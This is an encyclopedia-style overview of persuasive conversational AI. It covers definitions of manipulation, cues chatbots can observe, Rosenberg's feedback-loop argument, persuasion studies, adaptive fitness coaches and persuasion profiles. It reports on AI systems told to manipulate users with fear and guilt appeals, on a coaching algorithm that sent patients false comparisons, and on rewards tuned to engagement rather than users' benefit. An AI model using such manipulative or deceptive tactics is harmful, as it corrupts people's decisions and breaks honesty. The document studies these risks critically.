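# Persuasive AI: behavioural cues, manipulation and propaganda in conversational systems

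## Persuasion, manipulation and the behavioural cues in a conversation

Persuasive AI is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. Its most discussed form is the conversational system, software that exchanges messages or speech with a person and can adapt each reply to what the person last said. Most of today's conversational systems, including ChatGPT, the best known, run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from text how to generate replies. People use them for advice about money, health and politics, for coaching and for company. Businesses, campaigns and governments can use the same software to sell products, canvass voters or spread propaganda.

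Unlike a poster, which shows everyone the same words, a chatbot responds to what each user says. Someone who tells it that the gym is too expensive will get a reply about the price. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, argue that this back-and-forth creates a new kind of risk. The system can change its approach as the user responds, and a long exchange lets influence build up in steps too small to notice. Nobody reviews most of the output either. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, had already made a similar point about websites and apps, which, unlike a traditional billboard, adapt to the information they collect about each user.

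None of this establishes that chatbots persuade people by being responsive. A chatbot might persuade someone because it responded to their hesitation, or because it quickly produced many relevant facts. Much of the research on persuasive AI is about telling these two explanations apart.

### Kinds of influence

El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which uses threats or other incentives that leave no reasonable alternative. They divide persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that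 plants a false belief. Nudging, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, means arranging the setting of a choice to favour one option while leaving the others open.

A salesperson can try to sell a gym membership to a hesitant customer in several ways. Showing them good evidence that exercise lowers blood pressure is rational persuasion. Claiming that two places remain when there are fifty is deception. Playing on the customer's shame about their weight is manipulation, even if every word is true. A form with the annual plan already ticked is a nudge, and a threat to hurt the customer is coercion. Real cases are rarely this clear. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while body-shaming the client, and they concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice.

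Philosophers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers misleading frames and planted suspicions, but it fits guilt trips and nagging badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, the victim of a nagging teenager knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation, but this leaves out cases where the tactic works in full view.

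The rival accounts also have problems. Defining manipulation as bypassing reason altogether excludes almost all everyday tactics, while defining it as any non-rational influence includes dressing smartly for a job interview. An account based on trickery misses peer pressure, and most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure accept that it also takes other forms. The choice of definition affects which chatbot behaviours count as manipulative. A system that openly pleads with a user to stay might not qualify if manipulation must be hidden, but it would under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if the pleading exploits guilt in a way that degrades the user's decision.

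People disagree about nudges for the same reason. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people think. They are less comfortable with a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level, because that influences people without their noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

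Most definitions of manipulation also require an intention, which makes them difficult to apply to software. *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Burtell and Woodside, drops that requirement and covers any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended this.

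### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

Persuasion can be harmful in its method or in its result, and either can happen without the other. Susser and colleagues describe someone who wants the house cleaned and gets their partner to do it by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. The clean house hurts nobody, but the lie has corrupted the partner's decision, which El-Sayed and colleagues would call a process harm. They illustrate outcome harm with a person who follows honest, good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal. The child falls ill because of an allergy to one of the ingredients, which the person had no way of knowing about.

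On this view, manipulation always involves some process harm, though other considerations can outweigh it, as when a lie keeps a drunk friend from driving. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. The distinction is useful to developers because they can observe the process before the outcome. They can read transcripts before a release and count how often the system tries to make users feel guilty, but a transcript won't show them whether advice to count calories will reach someone who is already underweight.

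The seriousness of process harm is debatable. Klenk and Hancock, replying to Susser and colleagues in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If they are right, the claim that manipulative technology erodes autonomy needs evidence, not just a definition.

### What a system can observe

A behavioural cue is anything a person does that reveals a state or trait. An ordinary text chatbot receives far fewer of these cues than a human would in a face-to-face conversation. The model's input is text, made up of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the newest message. Anything else reaches the model only if the surrounding software records it and passes it on.

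| Cue | What it might reveal | Does a text chatbot receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Mood, knowledge, opinions | Yes |
| Objections | Which argument failed | Yes, if the person types them |
| Attempts to leave | Fading interest, other plans | Only as words, such as "I have to go"; closing the window adds no message |
| Past messages | Interests, habits, earlier worries | Yes within a conversation; from older ones if the product has a memory |
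| Reply time | Hesitation, distraction | Only if the software adds timestamps |
| Typing speed and deletions | Fluency, doubt | Only if the interface logs them |
| Voice | Emotion, certainty | No |
| Face and gaze | Emotion, attention | No |
| Sensor data, such as step counts | Activity, sleep, health | Only if an app supplies it |

Reply time is the cue people most readily assume a chatbot has. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that it usually doesn't, because the model is idle while the user thinks and can estimate elapsed time only from the amount of text or explicit time markers. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise when earlier information was out of date and needed checking again. The models did about as well as random guessing without timestamps, and even with them none scored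 above 65% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

Newer systems partly make up for this. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), models with access to a clock consulted it in 157 of 168 responses when the user's request omitted the date. Checking the clock helps a system notice that a week has passed. To know that someone paused for nine seconds before answering "yes", it would also need the time of its own previous message and a reason to check the clock at that point.

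Past messages are a much richer source. The software developer Simon Willison explained in 2025 that ChatGPT keeps a summary of a user's earlier conversations and inserts it into each new one. *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces parts of Willison's summary, including his town, his fondness for pelicans, his habit of double-checking information, his device, his local hour and the average length of his messages. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that his summary contained his messages from about 40 recent conversations, without the replies, and a count of the seconds since he had opened the page. Both men got these details by asking ChatGPT to print them, so some could be invented, although Rehberger checked the structure on two accounts.

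Larger samples now exist. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) draws on ChatGPT histories that 80 people obtained using their European data-protection rights and then donated. The researchers found 1,058 conversations in which ChatGPT had updated its memory of the user.

A chat interface could be designed to record typing rhythm as well as text. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a chatbot that logged key presses, pauses and backspaces from 40 students across 1,270 questions. A language model then estimated each student's expertise in the subject of the question on a five-point scale. Its average error was 0.40 points with both text and keystrokes, and 0.49 with text alone. The paper's main comparison is with an older method, which had an error of 1.16, but the text-only result better shows how much the keystrokes added. They improved the estimates slightly, and most of the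 accuracy came from the wording. Students also preferred answers pitched at their level, although the chatbot used their self-reported level in that part of the study.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

The best-known argument that such cues make conversational AI dangerous is in Louis Rosenberg's *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), a workshop paper from the months after ChatGPT's release. Rosenberg starts with a salesperson, who makes a pitch, watches the reaction, adjusts the pitch and tries again. Engineers call this pattern feedback control, and the standard example is a thermostat. The owner sets a target temperature, called the "reference". A thermometer, the sensor, measures the temperature of the house, which is the system under control. The thermostat, the controller, compares the reading with the target and turns the heating up or down.

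Rosenberg then applies the same model to persuasion. The AI is the controller, the person is the system, and the reference is whatever a sponsor or a state wants the person to buy or believe. Microphones, cameras and the person's own words serve as the sensors. The AI tries a line of argument, measures the reaction, changes tactics and repeats, and each round is supposed to bring the person closer to the target. Rosenberg expected such systems to draw on personal data that platforms already hold, read faces and pupils more finely than any human could, and remember which appeals had worked on each user. He ends the paper by asking regulators to ban platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes.

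A conversation with a goal can be described as a control loop, like a thermostat's, and an operator can already write a hidden goal into a chatbot's instructions. But a thermostat works for two reasons that may not apply to persuasion. Its sensor measures the quantity its owner cares about, and more heat reliably makes a house warmer. A webcam can record a widened pupil but can't measure belief, so researchers need to show that pupil size tracks persuasion rather than, say, a change in light. They also need to show that switching tactics in response persuades people more than keeping the original tactic, and that a system gets better at this with the same person over time.

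Rosenberg's paper does not test these empirical claims. It cites research on detecting fleeting facial expressions and how facial colour conveys emotion, but no experiment in which a system that could see people's reactions persuaded more of them than one that could not. Its evidence of strategic skill is DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego, which is a very different task from persuading a stranger to take out a loan. A direct test would give two identical systems the same goal and facts, let only one receive the cue, and compare the results.

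### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers ask people how strongly they support a policy, from 0 to 100. They assign half at random to a chatbot that argues for the policy and half to a chat about something unrelated, then ask everyone again. The treated group moves from an average of 50 to 62. The control group moves from 50 to 51. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

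(62 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 11 points.

The subtraction matters because people's answers drift when they face the same question twice, and without a control group that drift would be counted as the chatbot's effect. The average doesn't show how the change was spread across people, since 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11, or that one person in five moved by 55 and the rest did not move.

The choice of control group also determines what a study measures. Comparing a persuasive conversation with an unrelated chat shows the conversation's whole effect, while comparing it with a static message that has the same aim shows only what the conversation adds to reading. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used static messages as the control in nine studies at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States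 and India. Some people talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro about a policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others turned over information cards that favoured the same position.

Akbulut and colleagues reported odds ratios instead of points. If 30 in 100 people change sides after a chat and 20 in 100 do so after reading cards, the odds are 30/70 and 20/80, and the ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In their studies, the conversation was usually more persuasive than the cards on policy and finance. This pattern did not hold for health, where people whose chatbot had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate were less likely than the card readers to strengthen an existing preference.

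The same studies distinguish propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how far it changes beliefs or behaviour. In the policy conversations, an instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt from 8.8% to 30.3%. The instruction had no significant effect on how many people changed their views or acted on them. On this evidence, counting manipulative phrases in a transcript is a reasonable way to look for process harm but a poor measure of how well the persuasion works.

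### Opinions and actions

Moving a slider to show agreement takes little effort. People may do it out of politeness, or agree only briefly and do nothing afterwards. Burtell and Woodside cite a 1953 warning from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues that someone can appear persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour. Behaviour can also change when the rating barely does. A person who already supports a cause has little room to move on the scale, but may sign something for the first time when asked.

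Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured effects on both opinion and action in 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade them to sign real petitions, on causes from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare, and only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed. Compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, the share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Support for the petitions rose too, but the chatbot versions that shifted opinion most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

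With so few versions to compare, only a strong correlation would have shown up (above roughly 0.7 in the second experiment), so a moderate link remains possible. The split between opinions and signatures is more believable because opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Signing a petition is a small act, and the participants were paid to complete the conversation, so the result may not extend to voting or giving up smoking.

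Different tactics also worked best for the two outcomes. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on information about the issue shifted opinion the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. The largest rise in signatures, 23.7 points, came from a version that could choose among all the tactics during the conversation, the study's closest equivalent to Rosenberg's controller. The best single tactic, helping people plan when and how they would act, raised signatures by 21.2 points. Some of the 2.5-point difference may come from having more tactics to use rather than from adapting to the person.

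## Fitness coaching that adapts to what the user does

Rosenberg's thermostat analogy fits fitness coaching better than most kinds of persuasion, because the coach is trying to change how many steps the user takes, and a wristband can count them. The software can detect within half an hour whether the user went for a walk after receiving its message.

Researchers have tested adaptive fitness coaches for about a decade. Most of these coaches send short, prewritten messages to the user's phone rather than holding a conversation. Before each message, the software collects data such as the time of day, the user's location, how far they have walked and how they responded to earlier messages. It then picks a message or sends nothing, counts the steps that follow, and updates its estimate of how well that choice works in similar situations. Because only the choice and timing of the messages can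 adapt, the effect of adapting is easier to isolate than in an open conversation.

### How a bandit algorithm picks a message

Many of these coaches use a method called a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines wants to play the one that pays best, but can only find it by spending money on the others too. Similarly, a coach can only find out which message works best by trying the others. The method is "contextual" because the algorithm has some information about the situation before it chooses. The quantity it tries to increase, in this case walking, is called the reward. Bandits are a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions.

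Thompson sampling is a popular way to decide when to try a message that looks weaker. Suppose a coach has two messages, one that praises the user and one that compares them with other people. Before sending either, the algorithm treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each message. Statisticians call this a uniform prior and write it as Beta(1,1), a beta distribution, which is a curve showing how plausible each success rate is. If the user walks after receiving a message, the algorithm adds one to the first number in that message's distribution. If they don't, it adds one to the second.

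After ten tries of each message, praise has led to a walk six times and comparison three times:

- Praise: Beta(1 + 6, 1 + 4) = Beta(7,5), with a mean of 7/12, or 0.58.
- Comparison: Beta(1 + 3, 1 + 7) = Beta(4,8), with a mean of 4/12, or 0.33.

These updated curves are the posteriors. An algorithm that always chose the higher mean would send praise from now on and collect no more data on comparison, even if comparison had only had an unlucky start. Thompson sampling instead draws one success rate at random from each curve and sends the message with the higher draw. One day the draws might be 0.52 for praise and 0.41 for comparison, so the user gets praise. The next day they might be 0.44 and 0.49, so the user gets the comparison.

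With these two curves, comparison wins about one draw in ten. When it wins and the user then goes for a walk, its curve becomes Beta(5,8) and its mean rises to 0.38. If the user doesn't, the mean falls to 0.31. The curves narrow as results build up. After 100 messages of each kind, with 60 walks following praise and 30 following comparison, comparison would win less than one draw in ten thousand.

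Context can reverse the choice. Here are the same 20 results, split by time of day:

| Message | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1 walk in 5: Beta(2,5), mean 0.29 | 5 walks in 5: Beta(6,1), mean 0.86 |
| Comparison | 2 walks in 5: Beta(3,4), mean 0.43 | 1 walk in 5: Beta(2,5), mean 0.29 |

Praise is better overall, but comparison is ahead in the morning. Five tries prove very little, though, and each extra fact about the situation leaves fewer tries for each combination of facts. Five yes-or-no facts make 32 combinations. Coaches therefore often use a regression, which estimates how much each fact adds to or subtracts from a message's effect, so that a result in one situation also informs the others.

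### The HeartSteps trials

The longest-running research programme of this kind is HeartSteps, an American walking app first tested in 2015. In the first trial, the app decided at random whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion, up to five times a day for six weeks, and did not learn from their responses. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, compares moments with and without a message instead of groups of people. A walking suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by an average of 24%, or 59 steps. The increase was 107%, or 271 steps, at the start of the study and shrank over time.

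Other trials show the same decline. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a six-week study of 93 students, sending any message at first added 729 steps a day, but the effect faded. A coaching system therefore has to learn quickly, before people stop paying attention, without wearing them out with messages.

In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) designed the learning algorithm for the second version to address both problems. They used data from the first trial as the algorithm's prior, so it did not start from nothing. At five points in the day, it decides whether to send a suggestion based on the user's location, recent steps, the temperature and other factors. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. If the sensors suggest that the user is driving, the app sends nothing.

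To limit the burden on users, the algorithm also tracks a "dosage" of suggestions. At each decision point, it multiplies the previous dosage by 0.95 and adds one if the user has received a suggestion since the last decision. A single suggestion's contribution halves in a little under three days. Liao and colleagues use the dosage to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce later walking, and the expected benefit has to exceed that reduction.

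Thompson sampling then gives a probability of sending the suggestion, which the team kept between 20% and 80%. Even when the algorithm estimated that a message would almost certainly help, it withheld the message at least one time in five. This means users walk somewhat less, but, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World (2026)* explains, the randomness lets researchers estimate the messages' effects afterwards and improve the next version.

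The later trials were longer but still small. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists 59 people for six months in version 2, 60 for nine months in version 3 and 79 for a year in version 4. It describes the participants in versions 2 and 3 as cardiac patients, but Liao and colleagues wrote that version 2 was for people with mildly raised blood pressure.

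Random choices can produce patterns that look like learning, so Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, tested whether the HeartSteps algorithm had really adapted to its users. They reran it 500 times on simulated users for whom the suggestions made no difference. In the real data, the algorithm had consistently predicted a benefit from suggestions for 17 of the 63 users with enough data, more than in any of the simulations. In similar tests, it appeared to have learned that suggestions worked differently depending on where people were and how regular their walking was at that time of day. It had not learned anything reliable from how much they used the app, although the designers had expected this to matter.

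That is decent evidence that the algorithm picked up real patterns. It doesn't show that people walked more as a result. Showing that would require a comparison with a second group who received the same suggestions on a schedule that didn't adapt to their behaviour.

### Patients with diabetes

For *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017) ran a 26-week study of 27 people with type 2 diabetes who did not exercise regularly. Each patient agreed a weekly activity target with a doctor, and a phone app recorded walks of ten minutes or more. A comparison group of seven got the same text message every week, reminding them to exercise. For the other 20, the system chose each day between a warning that they needed to exercise, praise for their own progress, praise for outdoing others in their group, and no message at all. The system followed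 a preset rule for the first three months, then used a regression model retrained every day on how each patient's activity had changed after past messages.

Patients' walking increased slightly over time under the learned rule, but drifted down under the preset rule and in the control group. The patients who received personalised messages also had a larger fall in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, after allowing for their starting levels. However, their doctors could change their diet or medication during the study, and the control group had only seven people.

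The bigger problem is that the two groups differed in more than adaptation. One group got frequent, varied messages and the other got an identical reminder once a week, so variety alone could explain the result. Comparing the learned rule with the preset one avoids this problem, since both used the same messages, but the learned rule always came later in the study. The patients' own answers were mixed too. In the personalised group, 80% said the texts had helped them exercise more often, while nobody in the control group said so. Yet 67% of the control group said they had become more active, compared with 56% of the personalised group.

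### Adaptive against fixed messages

Even a large study can have this problem. *NudgeRank (2024)* reports that 84,764 users of a health app who got personalised messages for 12 weeks walked 6.17% more than users who got none. It doesn't compare personalised messages with fixed ones, which might have done just as well.

The best test so far is PEARL, a Google trial with Fitbit users (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). It enrolled 13,463 American adults for 60 days in 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got no messages from the study. The other three got one a day, in the morning or the afternoon, from the same library of about 155. For the "random" group, the software chose the theme and time at random. For the "fixed" group, it gave more weight to themes that matched the obstacles people had named in an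 opening survey, such as poor planning, and never changed this weighting. For the adaptive group, a contextual bandit chose the theme and time using people's survey answers, age, weight, recent steps and ratings of earlier messages. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours compared with the person's usual level.

People in the study walked about 5,600 steps a day beforehand. The adaptive group's extra gain in daily steps, compared with each of the other groups, was:

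| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Fixed messages | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

Adaptation beat fixed messages by about 4% of a normal day's steps for one month. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen as their main test, the advantage could have been anything from slightly below zero to nearly 300 steps, so a small lasting benefit is still quite possible. The analysis covers only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled, because the rest withdrew, did not qualify or recorded too few days.

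The fixed group's messages were personalised to address the obstacles each user had reported, but they worked no better than random ones. To explain this, Lee and colleagues point to messages that wrongly assumed people had pavements or stairs nearby, and to obstacles that change from day to day. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, a study of cardiac patients, found that texts raised the number of steps in the following hour by 17% early on, but that two simpler kinds of personalisation, using the patient's name and tailoring the text to the day of the week, made no significant difference.

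Some of PEARL's advantage may come from finding out which messages work on most people, rather than from adapting to each person's reactions. The algorithm pooled data from everyone in its group. The features that influenced it most were people's step patterns before the study, their weight and their age, none of which depended on how they responded to messages. The previous day's steps mattered less, and people's ratings of messages were not among the most important features. The adaptive group also got more messages about people's ability to exercise, which were popular in every group. To separate the two effects, a trial would need another group whose algorithm learned the best message on average and sent it to everyone.

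### Coaches built on language models

An LLM can write a new message for each person and ask why they missed Tuesday's run, which a fixed library of messages can't do. Whether this gets people moving is much less clear. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of 13 studies, found only three that measured activity objectively and two that followed people over time.

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomised comparisons. The Bloom app runs on iPhone and has an LLM coach called Beebo, which can look up the user's Apple Watch data, discuss obstacles and help draw up a weekly plan. For four weeks, 26 people used the full app and 28 used a version without the LLM. The second group still made weekly plans, received reminders written from templates and watched a virtual garden grow as they completed their activities.

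Across both groups, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. The gain was 692 steps smaller with Beebo than without, but the uncertainty is large enough to include no difference or a modest benefit. Activity seemed to hold up better from week to week in the Beebo group, but this was also inconclusive. The groups differed more clearly in how people felt. Belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale among people with Beebo, against 0.8 among those without. In interviews, both groups mostly credited the plans, the reminders and the garden with keeping them on track.

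Bloom compared an app that included all its LLM features with one that had no LLM, so its results show little about the effect of adaptation alone. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users (2025)* describes a coach that collected even more cues, including typing time, pauses, edits and Apple Health data, but only seven students used it. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories (2026)*, clinicians and lifestyle coaches judged the plans, but the effect on users' habits has not yet been measured.

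The current evidence that adaptation beats fixed messages comes from PEARL's bandit and is limited to one month, and no LLM coach has matched it. Longer trials could add to this evidence. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial of a digital assistant for physical activity. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a planned trial that will follow 150 cardiac patients for about 36 weeks, half of them with personalisation by reinforcement learning.

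### Persuasion profiles

A coach that records which messages work on someone also learns how to influence them. In the early 2010s, Maurits Kaptein and his colleagues made this the main purpose of the system. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems (2011)* defines a persuasion profile as a set of estimates of how susceptible one person is to different persuasive strategies. "Means" refers to how a system persuades, as opposed to what it persuades someone to do. An online shop adapts the product when it recommends running shoes because someone bought shorts, and adapts the means when it tells one customer that experts recommend the shoes and another that most runners buy them.

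A system can build such a profile from a questionnaire or from the user's behaviour. *Personalizing persuasive technologies (2015)* explains the behavioural method and presents three field studies of personalised systems. In the worked example, the system would keep one beta curve per influence principle for each person. If someone acted on two of ten appeals to authority and seven of ten appeals to what others do, their profile would be Beta(3,9) for authority and Beta(8,4) for social proof, and the next message would probably mention what other people do.

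In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) tested profiles in email reminders meant to keep people using a service, in a field trial with 1,129 people. A profile is potentially more sensitive than a step count because it describes how a person responds to pressure. A company could collect it while encouraging someone to walk, then use it to sell them insurance. That would only work if people's susceptibilities carry over between settings, but someone who follows a doctor's advice about walking may ignore an expert's advice about insurance.

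### What makes a coach acceptable

Most people would accept a coach that pushes them towards a goal they chose. The diabetes patients agreed their targets with a doctor, and Beebo asked people what they wanted to do and why. Deferring to users has drawbacks, however. One Bloom participant complained that the coach accepted whatever they proposed and never pushed them further, and another felt it was talking them out of exercising.

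A good goal doesn't excuse a dishonest method. In the diabetes study, the most effective message told patients that they were exercising more than the average person in their group, but there were no groups. Yom-Tov and colleagues state that the messages "did not necessarily reflect reality" and explain that they left the choice of message unrestricted so that the algorithm could learn. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions this is deception, even though more walking was good for the patients. The algorithm couldn't distinguish true messages from false ones and would have favoured whichever got people walking. Designers can prevent this by controlling which messages the algorithm can choose from. The software could check that a comparison is true before sending it, much as HeartSteps checks whether the user is driving.

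Openness also means telling people that the coach is testing different appeals on them and keeping the results. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* reports two studies of how choice, disclosure and the use of several strategies affect compliance. Compliance alone can't settle whether to disclose, though. If people resist a tactic once they know about it, that may be a reason not to use it. Users should also be able to leave easily. PEARL's participants could turn off notifications in the app's settings, and 1,522 of them formally withdrew.

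The coach's choice of message depends on its reward, which the user never sees. The owner of the two-message coach could reward the algorithm when people open the app instead of when they walk. If users opened the app after two of the ten praise messages and eight of the ten comparisons, perhaps because they wanted to see who was ahead of them, the posteriors would be Beta(3,9) for praise and Beta(9,3) for comparison, with means of 0.25 and 0.75. The algorithm would then send comparisons almost every time, although people walked half as often after them as after praise. If the reward were sales of running shoes, the algorithm would favour whichever message sold more shoes, and users might not know that this was the aim. Training a chatbot on user approval raises a similar problem, because what people like in the moment may not help them.

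In Bloom, people with the LLM coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the control group, with no clear gain in steps. A company that judged the coach only by time in the app would consider it a great success.

The reward also affects how a coach treats someone who is about to quit. PEARL's algorithm looked only 24 hours ahead, so its reward did not depend on whether people were still active, or still using Fitbit, a month later. Lee and colleagues think this may be why the effect weakened, and they recommend a reward that gives weight to long-term habits. That makes sense if the software measures the habit itself. An algorithm rewarded for continued use of the app will learn to send whatever stops people from leaving, including people who now walk every day and no longer need a coach.

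## Voice assistants and nonverbal cues

An automated fitness coach can count a user's steps but can't tell whether they groaned at its message. A voice assistant might detect the groan, and a robot with a camera might detect a frown. Rosenberg's feedback loop relies on such cues. The concern is that a machine able to read them will be more persuasive than one that only has the user's words.

To use nonverbal cues to persuade, a voice assistant has to detect the cue, change what it does in response, and win over more people than it would have otherwise. It can detect fear in a voice without changing its response, or soften its tone without persuading more people. Researchers have plenty of evidence on detection, some on adaptation and very little on whether adapting to tone or expression makes a system more persuasive.

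### How software reads an emotion

Emotion recognition software learns from labelled examples. For faces, developers train a neural network to predict the label on a photograph from its pixels. The label can be a category, such as anger, or a pair of numbers for valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how worked up the person is). If both run from −1 to 1, delight might score 0.8 for valence and 0.6 for arousal, and boredom −0.3 and −0.7. Voice software does much the same with recordings, using features such as pitch, loudness and rhythm.

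Emotion recognition software predicts a label from an expression without observing the feeling, and a high test score only means that its predictions usually match the labels. Critics doubt that expressions map onto emotions reliably enough to infer one from the other. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing consensus among emotion researchers that sorting facial movements into rigid categories is "fundamentally flawed". A knitted brow during a negotiation could mean anger or concentration. People's resting expressions also change as they get tired or start to like each other, and people from different cultures can interpret the same expression differently. Valence and arousal scores can capture small changes in expression, but not what caused them. European lawmakers cited similar doubts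 when they restricted emotion recognition at work and in schools.

### Detecting distress without acting on it

Many voice assistants can't respond to tone. They turn speech into text, pass the text to an LLM and read its reply aloud, so the model receives the same text for a tearful "I'm fine" as for a cheerful one. Newer "realtime" systems take in the audio directly.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four real-time voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in staged phone calls. A crying caller told an emergency dispatcher that nothing was wrong, a frightened customer authorised a bank transfer of $8,400, and a sarcastic caller agreed to volunteer at a food drive. In each case the right response depended on the caller's voice, but the systems followed the words in 59 of 60 calls and hung up on the crying caller every time.

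When the researchers played the opening clip and asked how the speaker sounded, three of the four systems could usually tell whether the speaker was distressed, frightened or sarcastic. The fourth, one of Alibaba's, said that both the frightened customer and the calm one sounded frightened. Telling the systems not to rely on the words alone helped in the bank scenario, where they escalated 15 of the 20 calls in which the customer sounded frightened. With the crying caller, the instruction made them more likely to mention the distress, but they still ended 19 of 20 calls.

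The speech was synthetic and each condition had only five runs, but human listeners recognised the intended emotion every time, so the cues were present. People also make mistakes on harder material. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that should depend on the caller's voice, listeners picked the intended cue in 78% of judgments, compared with 26% expected from guessing. In both tests the researchers knew the right answer because they had specified the emotion in advance. The right answer is less certain with a real caller, whose voice might be shaky from fear or from a bad cold.

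An operator who wanted a voice assistant to exploit hesitation would need more than a microphone, but some companies do sell systems designed to adapt to emotion. In *No Hard Feelings*, Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues had 394 people call a simulated bank about a missing $500. The bank used a voice assistant made by Hume AI that estimates emotions from speech. One version acknowledged the caller's feelings and adjusted its tone, while the other stayed polite and professional. When the assistant repeatedly misunderstood callers, those with the empathic version were more satisfied (4.34 against 3.36) and less verbally aggressive. When the call went smoothly, the two versions did about equally well.

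That is evidence that an empathic manner helps, but the experiment doesn't isolate the value of reading the caller's voice. The versions also used different words, and "I'm sorry, this must be frustrating" would suit almost anyone whose bank has lost $500 and keeps misunderstanding them. One of the researchers works for Hume AI, whose software also supplied the study's anger readings. Customer satisfaction also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was persuaded. *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that receives information about emotions detected from users' faces, and *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts to the speaker's emotion. In both projects, people judged qualities such as empathy or emotional fit rather than persuasion.

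### Agents that copy head movements

Mimicry is a simpler form of adaptation because the system doesn't need to work out what anyone is feeling. In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) put people in virtual reality with a computer-controlled character that presented an argument. For some participants, the character copied the listener's head movements with a four-second delay. For others, it replayed an earlier participant's head movements, so it still moved like a person but wasn't responding to the listener.

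The mimicking character was more persuasive and made a better impression, although people didn't notice the copying. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that the 69 students knew they were dealing with a computer. The experiment is close to the direct test that Rosenberg's theory needs, and its result supports the theory.

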